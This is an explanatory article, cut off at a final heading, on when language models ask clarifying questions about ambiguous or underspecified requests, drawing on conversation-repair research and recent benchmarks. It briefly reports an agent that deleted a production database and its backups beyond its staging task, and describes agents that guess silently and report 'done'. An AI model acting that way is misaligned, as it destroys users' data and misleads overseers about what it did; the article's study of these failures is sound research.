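# Clarifying questions from language models facing ambiguous or underspecified requests

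## What is an ambiguous or underspecified request?

A clarifying question is one a language model asks its user to learn what a request means or to get something it lacks. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. People write to these models as they write to colleagues, briefly and leaving a lot out. Some requests are ambiguous, meaning they have several readings, and some are underspecified, meaning they omit a fact the task needs. The model may ask about the gap, or it may make an assumption and continue. Research on clarifying questions is mostly about which of these the model does and which it should do.

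A person might type "delete the old logs" to a model with access to a company's servers. Logs are files in which software records what it has done. By "old" the person may mean older than a month, or she may mean the logs of a server that the company retired last year. If she meant the retired server and the model goes by age, it erases records of the live system that an engineer may need to trace a fault. "Logs" may mean only debugging output, or it may include access records that the company has a legal duty to keep. "Delete" could mean wiping the files or moving them to an archive. The model could also shorten the period for which the system keeps logs, which would continue to destroy records long after everyone has forgotten the request. Deleting too little wastes some disk space, but the other mistakes may be impossible to undo.

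A model in this position is an agent, meaning that it takes actions through tools over many steps. The model proposes a command, a surrounding program (the harness) runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on chores of this kind, such as deleting stale branches, clearing caches and shortening log retention. It counts acting on the wrong object separately from acting more broadly than the job required. The paper also describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the real system, but its instruction did not confine it to that copy. The agent deleted the production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

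### Ambiguity, missing information and contradiction

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different responses. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has two good answers, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for general release. An instruction to remove "the stale config" from a machine is also ambiguous if several files fit that description.

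A request is underspecified when it lacks information needed to reliably produce the result the user wants. For example, "What's the capital?" omits the country. A technical example is a request that names a data file but omits what to produce from it.

Some requests contain instructions that cannot all be followed. For example, a traveller might ask to land in Rome before noon on a flight that leaves London at 1 p.m., or a programmer might write "leave the database structure alone, and add a column for phone numbers". *ReIn* (2026), a paper on recovering from errors in conversation, classes such contradictions as a kind of ambiguous request, along with unclear pronouns and multiple readings. This makes sense because somebody has to decide which instruction takes priority. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that even spelling out every requirement did not consistently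 improve results, partly because requirements conflict and partly because models follow long lists of them imperfectly.

Ambiguity and underspecification are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the person means to pose, and underspecified when the problem is clear but some fact about the case is missing. It argues that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the rival readings are in the wording, whereas a model can fill in missing information with an assumed value without anyone noticing. The claim about missing information holds up better than the one about ambiguity, since nothing in the Harry Potter question looks doubtful until one reads about the premiere. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that shows on the surface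 from ambiguity that only background knowledge reveals. It also separates open-ended requests from ambiguous ones. "Suggest a name for my cat" has many good answers, but they do not depend on different readings of the request, so no clarifying question is necessary.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues define underspecification exactly for tasks that can be written as a puzzle. The puzzle consists of a set of variables, the rules connecting them, the values already known, and a target value Y that the person wants. It is underspecified if at least two complete assignments fit the rules and the known values but give different values of Y. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values, whatever they are, fixes Y. The size k of the smallest sufficient set measures how much is missing. Suppose Y is an animal that can swim, and shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle all remain possible.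 Asking in turn about gills, eggs and feathers settles every case, so k is 3, although the first question is enough to identify a shark, while a turtle takes all three. Real requests seldom come with a list of variables, but the model has still asked enough once every remaining possibility calls for the same response.

The effect of an unclear request also depends on which part is unclear. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a task into its goal, its context (the files, sources and operating details) and its constraints (what the agent may do and what it must leave alone). They took 48 computer tasks, made each part in turn either ambiguous or missing, and ran every version with five models in four harnesses. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear context mostly increased the effort required. Unclear constraints lowered the completion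 rate by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended restrictions fell by 73 points.

Some of this comes from the scoring. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask about its goal was scored as not finishing, and an agent could fail on a restriction nobody had told it about. But unstated restrictions are also the problem with the logs. An agent that doesn't know about the legal duty deletes the access records, completes the task, and leaves no sign of a problem.

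### What a model can do about a gap

Six responses are open to it.

| Response | With "delete the old logs" |
|---|---|
| Look for the answer | List the log folders and read the company's retention policy before acting |
| Ask | "Do you mean the debugging logs, and older than what?" |
| State an assumption and proceed | Delete debugging logs over 90 days old, and say that this was the assumption |
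| Answer several readings | Prepare a separate command for each reading and explain what it would remove |
| Decline | Leave everything alone because the instruction is too vague |
| Guess silently | Delete something and report that the job is done |

Agents also stop without doing any of these. Ji and colleagues have a category for runs in which the agent analyses the situation or rehearses a command, then ends without completing the task or asking a question.

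When the answer is on a disk or a web page, an agent should usually look it up first, which spares the user an interruption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres its advice to designers on the limit of this approach, saying that an agent should distinguish uncertainty that further searching can resolve from information that only the user has. For example, an agent can find a retention policy on a server, but only the user knows which server she meant. An agent can often state an assumption or cover several readings instead of asking, at least while the result is easy to reverse.

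A wrong guess is hardest to catch when the model doesn't say it is guessing, because the reader can't tell from the reply whether the guess was right. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) describes how the reader's next decision can then rest on the assumption hidden in a single best guess.

Which response a model tends to give depends heavily on its training, and two training methods come up repeatedly in this literature. Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushes a model towards replies that people, or a second model imitating their judgments, rate higher. Training on checkable rewards uses a program, such as a test suite, to decide whether the result is right, and reinforces whatever led to a pass. Studies of clarifying questions also need someone to answer thousands of them. Most use a simulated user, a second language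 model that plays the person and usually has the full request. This is cheap, but it makes failed conversations harder to interpret, because the cause may be a bad question or an unhelpful simulated reply.

### How common the problem is

The estimate of ambiguity that later papers cite most comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which used 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found several, they rewrote the question once per answer so that each version had only one. In the two parts of the dataset set aside for testing models, 51% and 56% of the questions had more than one answer. In the much larger training part, where a single worker handled each question, the share was 47%. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an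 event (39%). For example, a question about a television couple's wedding is ambiguous if they marry informally in one season and legally in another. Unclear references to people and things accounted for 23%, and dependence on the date for 13%.

"More than half" should therefore be treated with caution. The count rises with the effort annotators put into finding readings, and some of the readings they found are doubtful. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner set of 100 questions from the collection. They removed items such as "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which annotators had split by year although "latest" has one answer. They also found valid readings that the annotators had missed.

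More recently, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a small language model to classify questions from four standard test sets as fully specified or underspecified, counting ambiguous questions as underspecified. Their title is a real search query that doesn't specify which championship, what measure of wealth, or what date. The share of underspecified questions ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions written to have one answer, to 53.4% in FRAMES, which contains multi-step questions. The classifier agreed with expert labels on only 77% of a small trial set, and some of its labels are odd. For example, it marked a question about the disease that killed Franz Liszt's father as underspecified because historians dispute the cause of death, but that is a gap in the historical record, not in the question. The range is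 plausible only as a rough estimate.

Both counts concern trivia and short factual queries. It is harder to observe what people leave out of requests for longer work. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and selected 203 cases in which the researcher rephrased a query after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final version included information missing from the first. Researchers most often added the scope of the question, such as a period or place (45% of the 176), followed by the precise technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). Because the study selected only conversations with rephrased queries, it can't be used to estimate how often people leave such information out.

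In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) measured how much omissions lower models' scores. They gathered 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums, such as "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?", and paired each with a rewrite that supplied the missing details, in this case the video game and the quest. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the originals and 57.6% on the rewrites. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, went from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by less than rewriting them did, which suggests that search is of limited use until the model knows what to search for.

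The 653 questions were filtered from 86,052 candidates, partly by removing those that strong models found easy, so they can't be used to estimate how common such questions are. The gain also reflects more than unspoken intent, because the rewrites put into words things that were visible in the picture. For example, a model that could not recognise the game was told its name.

### Ambiguous to whom?

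The small model gained twice as much as the large one, which suggests that whether a request is missing information depends on the reader, something the counts don't capture. For example, a system administrator who retired the old server herself would find "delete the old logs" clear.

Tang and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. W(x) is the set of all correct answers to a question x, and M(x) is the subset that a particular model can produce. The question is ambiguous in the world if W(x) has more than one member, and ambiguous for the model if M(x) does. The example is therefore not ambiguous for a model that learned about only one of the films.

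To estimate M(x) without looking inside the model, the method uses "clarifications", which here are rewordings of the original question, not questions to the user. A valid rewording has exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original. Rewordings with the same answer are grouped together, so each correct answer corresponds to one group. The method has the model list all plausible answers several times, write a rewording to match each answer, and answer each rewording ten separate times. An answer stays on the list if the model gives it in at least six of those ten attempts. Larger models held more of the possible readings, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

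A simple policy follows: the model abstains if M(x) is empty, answers if it has one member, and asks if it has two or more. This policy fits what a given model can do, since a model cannot ask about a film it doesn't know. But if a person means the 1967 film and the model knows only the other one, the policy has the model answer about the wrong film. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, M(x) also leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. A question might still help in those cases.

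The effect of a gap depends on the reader, so it can also change over time. Yang and colleagues found that models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time without being asked to. But results from prompts with gaps were twice as likely to get worse when the developer changed the model or the wording, with accuracy sometimes dropping by more than 20%. A request that worked because the model guessed the missing requirement correctly may fail after an update, even if its wording stays the same.

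This research builds on an older worry that a system that follows only the literal words of a request can do harm. A clarifying question can prevent some of that harm. If a user asks a model to delete old logs, asking "Which logs?" takes a minute and can keep the company from losing records it needs. This works only if the model notices the gap and puts the right question to someone who can answer it. The user may not know that the access records are in the same folder as the old logs. If she doesn't, and the model asks whether to clear the whole folder, she will say yes in good faith.

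## How do people settle misunderstandings in conversation?

People also leave gaps in what they say to each other, and they usually clear up any confusion within seconds. Psychologists and sociologists have studied how they do it since the 1970s, and research on clarifying questions takes much of its vocabulary from that work.

### Grounding

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start with a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he first uttered it, because Barbara had not understood it.

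In Clark and Brennan's account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it. The contribution is complete once both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this standard the grounding criterion, and they call the joint work of reaching it grounding.

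People need more evidence that they have been understood when a misunderstanding would matter more. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit makes a number useless. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two friends arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar all evening anyway, he needs less evidence that the other has understood the plan. By the same reasoning, a request to delete files calls for more evidence of understanding than a request to name a cat.

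People look for signs of understanding as well as signs of trouble. Signs of understanding include a nod, an "uh huh" and a suitable next remark. An unsuitable remark reveals a misunderstanding, as when Chico Marx is asked where someone can get hold of him and replies that he is ticklish. This check can fail when a model guesses silently, because "Done" is a suitable reply to "delete the old logs" whichever logs the model took the user to mean.

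### Why people don't say everything at the start

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured how pairs of people reach an understanding. Two students sat with a screen between them, each with the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, which are abstract silhouettes built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in the right order. The other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order from what the director said. Both could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times, with the cards reshuffled each time.

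One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms sticking out in front. By the sixth round this had become "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns at speaking fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. They also checked details of their own, such as "kind of standing up?", on 37% of placements at first and 2% by the end. After the early questions, the pair could reuse the description they had settled on.

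Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that people follow a principle of least collaborative effort, meaning that they try to minimise the combined work of speaker and listener between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. When a speaker is short of time or doesn't know what the listener will recognise, it takes less work overall to offer a rough description and let the listener say what is missing. Older theories assumed, roughly, that the speaker would give a complete description straight away, using the shortest phrase that would pick out the right object.

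The principle also shapes the listener's questions. "What?" is easy to say but leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong, so matchers tried to show which part they were unsure about by asking questions like "Putting a shoe on?"

This helps explain why people send language models brief requests. Leaving things out is sensible when the listener will ask about whatever matters, but much riskier when the listener fills the gaps without asking.

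People don't always say so when they fail to understand. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who rejects a description risks offending the speaker, and risks looking incompetent if the description should have been enough. This encourages people to accept partial understanding, or even pretend to understand, in the hope that the gaps will be filled later or won't matter.

### Repair

Sociologists studied the same behaviour in recordings of everyday talk. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used the term "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding. They preferred it to "correction" because people often make repairs when there is no mistake, for example while searching for a name.

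Conversation analysts distinguish between starting a repair and completing it. Speakers fix most problems themselves before they finish their turn. A listener who notices a problem usually waits until the speaker has finished, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. The listener then tends only to point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. Clarifying questions usually work this way, with one person starting the repair and the other supplying the missing information.

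The more precisely a listener's prompt locates the problem, the stronger it is. "Huh?" is the weakest, question words such as "Who?" are stronger, and "You mean..." followed by a possible reading is stronger still. If one prompt fails, listeners move to a stronger one.

Schegloff and colleagues describe a real conversation in which a speaker mentions a cousin who "teaches there". The listener asks where, and the speaker answers "Columbia". The listener repeats "Columbia?" and the speaker says "uh huh". The listener's third question, "You mean Manhattan?", finally reveals that the speaker means a university in a place called Columbia. The speaker had already confirmed the word "Columbia", but the two understood it differently.

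All these recordings were in English. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested whether the pattern holds across languages. They filmed informal conversations among family and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener prompted a repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

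Three types of prompt accounted for 92% of the cases on average. An open request ("Huh?") doesn't specify where the problem is. A restricted request ("Who?") asks about one part of what was said. A restricted offer ("She had a boy?") gives an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

In every language, people tended to make the most specific type of request for clarification they could, although a purely selfish listener would say "Huh?" every time and leave the work to the speaker. The estimated probability that a request was open, like "Huh?", was 39% in ordinary conditions, 78% when noise had interfered and 76% when the listener had been busy with something else. If an open request failed to solve the problem, the probability that the next one was also open fell to about 17%.

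Suppose an engineer, Ana, calls across the office to her colleague Bilal, "Can you delete the old logs on the retired server?" The questions Bilal can ask depend on how much he has understood.

| What Bilal took in | His question | Ana's reply | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that Ana spoke | "Sorry?" (open) | "Can you delete the old logs on the retired server?" | Bilal 1, Ana 10 |
| All but the last few words | "On which server?" (restricted) | "The retired one." | Bilal 3, Ana 3 |
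| Every word, but the company has retired two servers | "The server we retired in March?" (offered reading) | "Yes." | Bilal 6, Ana 1 |

As the question becomes more specific, more of the work shifts from Ana to Bilal. Dingemanse and colleagues found the same shift in all 12 languages. They also found that a question and its answer together were, on average, about as long as the remark they repaired.

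Word counts leave out part of the effort. To offer a reading, Bilal has to know that there are two servers and guess which one Ana means. A wrong guess still helps, because Ana can settle the matter by saying "No, the other one." The open question takes the most effort from Ana, and in the third row it would achieve nothing. Repeating a sentence helps someone who misheard it, but it doesn't make an ambiguous request clearer. Mishearing is seldom a problem for a model that reads typed text, so "Huh?" is rarely useful there.

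### How often people ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* and *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* compare how often models and people take steps to settle misunderstandings, so the figures for people need to be interpreted with some care.

*On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, 2001) gives a much-used count of clarification requests, based on about 150,000 words of British speech from 59 transcripts. These requests made up just under 4% of sentences in everyday conversation, and just under 3% when the count included settings such as lessons and business meetings. A single expert marked all the transcripts.

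About 35% of these requests concerned which words the speaker had used, a question that would make no sense from a model reading text. Nearly half checked what the speaker was asserting or asking, as in "You phoned him?", and only about 15% asked what a particular expression meant or referred to. Without the questions about wording, the rate drops to roughly 2 to 2.5% of sentences.

People working on a shared task can ask more often. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues in which one person tells another what to build in a Minecraft-like world of coloured blocks. They counted 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, which they report as 3.1% and 3.7% of utterances, but the shares would be 5.4% and 6.5% of the 3,343 utterances they give as the total. Either way, the builders asked about four such questions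 per dialogue.

None of these rates is a target for a model. They use different units (minutes, sentences and utterances), and a model may answer one request with forty sentences, so even a well-placed question would be a small share of what it writes. The counts also include only the questions people asked, so they leave out cases where a listener pretended to understand.

### Where the comparison with a model fails

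Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect grounding. People talking face to face share their surroundings, see and hear each other, and can react while the other is still speaking. Email offers none of this, though the writer can revise a message before sending it and the reader can reread it.

A typed conversation with a model is closer to email. Replies come quickly and in order, but the model receives each message whole and cannot signal confusion halfway through a sentence. Getting feedback while speaking affects how people talk. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier experiment in which people described the same objects several times, and their descriptions shortened less when they spoke into a tape recorder than when a listener could respond.

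When messages don't arrive as the sender produces them, Clark and Brennan expect repairs that depend on the other person to take much more effort, so writers should put more work into the first message. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs make a similar point about novels and lectures, where the writer or speaker has to be understandable without being able to check whether the audience understands. The rephrased queries that Wen and colleagues collected suggest that people typing to a model often don't put in this extra work. These users write as briefly as people talk, but the medium lacks much of what makes brevity safe in conversation.

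The tangram players also had identical cards and knew it. Bilal works at the same company as Ana and may have helped retire the server. A model may have only the user's messages and the files it opens to work with. It shares less background with the user than these people share with each other, which suggests that it should ask clarifying questions more often than people do.

People in conversation also share the consequences of a mistake. In the tangram task, a bad description meant extra work for both students, who wanted to finish quickly and correctly. When a model deletes the wrong logs, the user suffers the loss. Asking a long or needless question also takes a person some effort, which helps keep questions short and specific. A model can write a long question with almost no effort, though the user still has to read it, so the model has no similar incentive to be brief unless its training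 or instructions provide one.

The last difference is memory. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how the knowledge two speakers share grows as they talk, and how each new reference draws on it. This is why "the ice skater" was enough by the sixth round. Within a single conversation, a model may do better than a person because it can consult the exact wording of what came before. But unless the system stores notes between conversations, the model starts each new one without that shared knowledge, like a matcher in the first round, while a returning user may still use short references that depend on it.

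### Do people and models ask at the same points?

Madge and colleagues avoid the problem of units by putting models in the same situations as people. In the Minecraft dialogues, an "architect" can see the target structure but cannot place blocks, and a "builder" places them on the architect's instructions. Madge and colleagues combined two earlier sets of expert annotations, one marking phrases that could refer to more than one thing and the other marking questions. They then gave several models the conversation up to a chosen point and compared the models' replies with what the human had done.

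People hardly ever asked about ambiguous references. In the block world, 16 phrases, such as "the red end", could refer to more than one thing, and the human participants asked about none of them at the time. They acted on one reading and then checked with a remark like "like that?". Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) asked a relevant question in five of the 16 cases, and DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion) did so in three.

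People asked questions when an instruction left out something about the task itself. One builder, told to add two blocks to either side of another, replied "what color blocks?" Builders also interrupted to ask whether a pattern was about to repeat, which could spare the architect several instructions. The models often produced sensible questions about colour or position, but they didn't anticipate patterns this way, or act first and then ask "like that?".

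This is weak evidence about what models do unprompted. The builder's instructions required the model to include a question if anything was potentially unclear, and provided a slot for one next to its list of blocks. The model could therefore place blocks and ask in the same reply, so asking didn't delay the work. One person judged which questions were relevant, and the models were small or old by current standards. Madge and colleagues link the greater readiness to ask with reasoning, which means working through a problem in steps before answering. But Llama 3.3 was also by far the largest model tested, so its size could explain its lead.

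The human habit of acting before asking makes sense in this game because the architect can see each block as it appears and the builder can remove it. A trial move often takes less effort than a question, but a wrong guess can take more. One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", guessed at the meaning and later had to rebuild a large part of the structure. At the same point, a model asked whether the blocks should be mirrored, and across which plane. A trial move is riskier for an agent deleting old logs, because it may be unable to restore them.

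## Do language models notice ambiguity, and do they ask about it?

Noticing that a request is unclear, asking about it, and asking the right question are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others. An agent told to "delete the old logs" may not notice that "old" has two readings. It may notice and delete something anyway. Or it may ask whether to compress the files first, which doesn't settle which logs the user meant. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) adds the step of using the reply, where some recent models also fail.

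Researchers can easily count clarifying questions because they appear in the model's replies. But they have to infer whether the model noticed an ambiguity, and different methods give different estimates of how often models do.

### Ways to measure noticing

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a request is ambiguous. An early version, CLAM (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022), gives a model a few worked examples and has it decide whether a new question needs a follow-up. CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether models can identify ambiguous requests and write clarifying questions for them. It remains hard for models with no special training in clarification. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) tested seven such models on it, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1, and the models judged between 53% and 62% of requests correctly. Larger models weren't reliably better,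 since the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beat the 32-billion one.

Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous also suggests that it might be, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. A second method avoids this by asking the model the original question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measuring how much the answers disagree. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two groups.

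Disagreement among a model's answers is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. A model that doesn't know a date will give scattered answers even when the question is clear, and a model that always picks the same reading of an ambiguous question will give the same answer every time.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, deal with both by changing the question. A model first writes several clarifications of the request, each of which settles on one reading. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" means the US. The model under test then answers every clarified version several times. Finally, a program pools all the answers and splits their entropy in two:

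H(Y|X) = I(Y;C|X) + average over C of H(Y|X,C)

Here X is the request, C is a clarification and Y is the answer. The mutual information, I(Y;C|X), measures how much the answer changes with the reading of the request, so this part of the uncertainty comes from the request itself. The last term is the disagreement that remains after the reading is fixed, which mostly reflects the model's ignorance.

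The question from earlier in the report, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?", can refer to the London premiere or the general release. Suppose both readings are equally likely, and a model knows that the premiere was on 4 November but is unsure about the release, answering 16 November half the time and 23 November the other half. Its pooled answers are 50% 4 November, 25% 16 November and 25% 23 November, which gives an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. With the reading fixed, the entropy is 0 for the premiere and 1 bit for the release, or 0.5 bits on average. So 0.5 bits come from the model's uncertainty about the release date, and the other 1 bit comes from the ambiguity of the request. The table compares this model with two others.

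| Case | Answers to the clarified versions | Total | From the request | From ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, model knows both dates | Premiere: 4 Nov. Release: 16 Nov | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ambiguous question, model knows only the premiere date | Premiere: 4 Nov. Release: 16 or 23 Nov | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Clear question about the premiere, model doesn't know the date | Every rewording: 4 or 11 Nov | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

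The top and bottom rows have the same total, so a method that only counts disagreement can't distinguish them. But a clarifying question would help in the top row and be useless in the bottom one, where the model should look up the date. In the middle row, the model needs to ask and may then also need to look something up.

The split doesn't detect ignorance when a model gives the same wrong date every time. It also misses the ambiguity if the model that writes the clarifications doesn't include the premiere as a possible meaning.

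That second limit matters a good deal in practice. Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of annotated Google queries. They scored each method by how often it would rank a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, so guessing scores 50%. Measuring disagreement between answers scored 54.9%, and asking the model whether the question was ambiguous scored 55.0%, both barely above chance. Using clarifications written by GPT-4 raised the score to 71.7%, and using the human annotators' own lists of readings raised it to 89.8%. The last figure is a ceiling, because those lists already record which questions have several readings, but the gap between 72% and 90% still suggests that the hard part is thinking of the readings. On a set of instructions with deliberately obvious ambiguity, GPT-3.5 scored 81.3% using its own clarifications.

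Zhang and Choi's method, IntentSim, measures uncertainty about what the user meant rather than about the answer. The model writes one clarifying question, then answers it ten times as the user. A smaller model groups replies that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the replies across these groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Eight of the ten replies chose awards won, which gives 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Weighting readings by likelihood is useful because a second reading doesn't always justify a question. For example, "She's from Boston" could mean Boston, Georgia, but it rarely does.

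IntentSim's results were modest. Zhang and Choi limited the system to asking about 10% of requests. Choosing those requests at random should bring about 10% of the improvement from asking about all of them. With GPT-3 answering AmbigQA questions, IntentSim got 17%, the same as choosing requests by how much the answers disagreed. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model it got 6%, worse than choosing at random. Its best result was 24%, with the same Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another.

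CLAIM, the method in Yang, Zhao and Dou's paper, uses disagreement between models to produce training data without human labels. Five different models answer a request, and CLAIM marks the request as needing a question if the entropy of their answers is 0.45 or more. One dissenting model is enough to reach this threshold, because a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, or 0.50 with natural logarithms. That model may simply lack the relevant information, so CLAIM adds another model that judges whether the request leaves out something essential, and a further one that decides when this judgment conflicts with the entropy result. When a request needs a question, CLAIM writes several candidates and simulates a reply to each. It then gives the five models each clarified request and keeps the question that most reduces their disagreement.

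Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 examples made this way. It judged 65% of CLAMBER requests correctly, 3 points better than the best untrained model. They also trained simpler versions without the final stage of reinforcement learning. The version with the full set of signals scored 62%. The version that learned from disagreement alone scored 49%, below all seven untrained models, although Yang and colleagues write that such versions beat them. Disagreement was more useful for choosing between questions. On another test set, 55% of the full version's questions were about the right gap, compared with 43% for a version whose training data was made without the selection step.

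### How much do models know without showing it?

The best-known claim about the gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is in the title of Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026). They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They gave ten models these questions and 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous ones, each limited to one reading. Six of the models were from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The text names Claude 3.5 models, but an appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models. Either way, all ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

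The study had three settings. In the first, the models answered the questions, and in the second, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, a separate model, GPT-5 nano, marked whether each reply from the first setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran the tasks both with and without Wikipedia passages about the question.

When the task was to answer, the models typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time and almost never refused. The model that asked clarifying questions most often did so about 5% of the time, and no OpenAI model reached 1%. The rates were even lower when the models were also given passages. Claude Sonnet, for example, asked for clarification on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without passages and 0.3% with them. These low rates are partly due to the prompt, which told the models to answer directly. But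 the test is close to ordinary chat use, where a person types a question and expects an answer.

The models' few requests for clarification were also poorly targeted. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 5.4% of clear questions and 4.9% of ambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B also asked more often on clear questions. Claude Sonnet did better, asking on 2.3% of ambiguous questions and 0.2% of clear ones, though that 2.3% is only about 13 of 575 ambiguous questions.

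The models don't show that they have noticed ambiguity. The evidence that they can recognise it comes from the judging task, in which most of them identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. That score alone proves little, because a model that called everything ambiguous would get 100%, and many of these models leaned that way. GPT-4o caught 80% of the ambiguous questions but also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 leaned the other way and judged 94% of the clear questions correctly but only 15% of the ambiguous ones.

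Balanced accuracy corrects for a model's tendency to favor one verdict by averaging its score on ambiguous questions with its score on clear ones. A model that always gives the same verdict or guesses at random gets 50%. The figures below are calculated from Su and Cardie's scores.

| Model | Ambiguous questions right | Clear questions right | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with passages |
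|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 59.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% | 59.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 53.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52.4% | 56.1% |
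| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| Average | 61.9% | 50.6% | 56.2% | 60.3% |

Without passages, the models called an average of 62% of ambiguous questions ambiguous. They also called 49% of clear questions ambiguous, although annotators had rewritten these to remove the ambiguity. The difference of about 12 points reflects how well the models could tell the two kinds of question apart, and it rose to 21 points with passages. Four of the ten models were within four points of guessing when they had no passages.

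The labels may make the models look worse than they are. Tang and colleagues found valid readings in AmbigQA that the annotators had missed, so some questions labeled "clear" are probably ambiguous, and a model that called them ambiguous was right. Even so, "knowing" overstates what most of these models could do. The title fits the better ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, which could distinguish ambiguous from clear questions to some degree but hardly ever asked for clarification.

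With the passages, the models' average score rose by 11 points on clear questions and fell by 3 on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, and so call more questions clear whether or not they are. This explains part of the change, but a shift towards "clear" alone would have lowered the score on ambiguous questions by about as much as it raised the score on clear ones. The passages also seem to have helped the models tell clear questions from ambiguous ones a little better.

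### Can ambiguity be read from a model's internal states?
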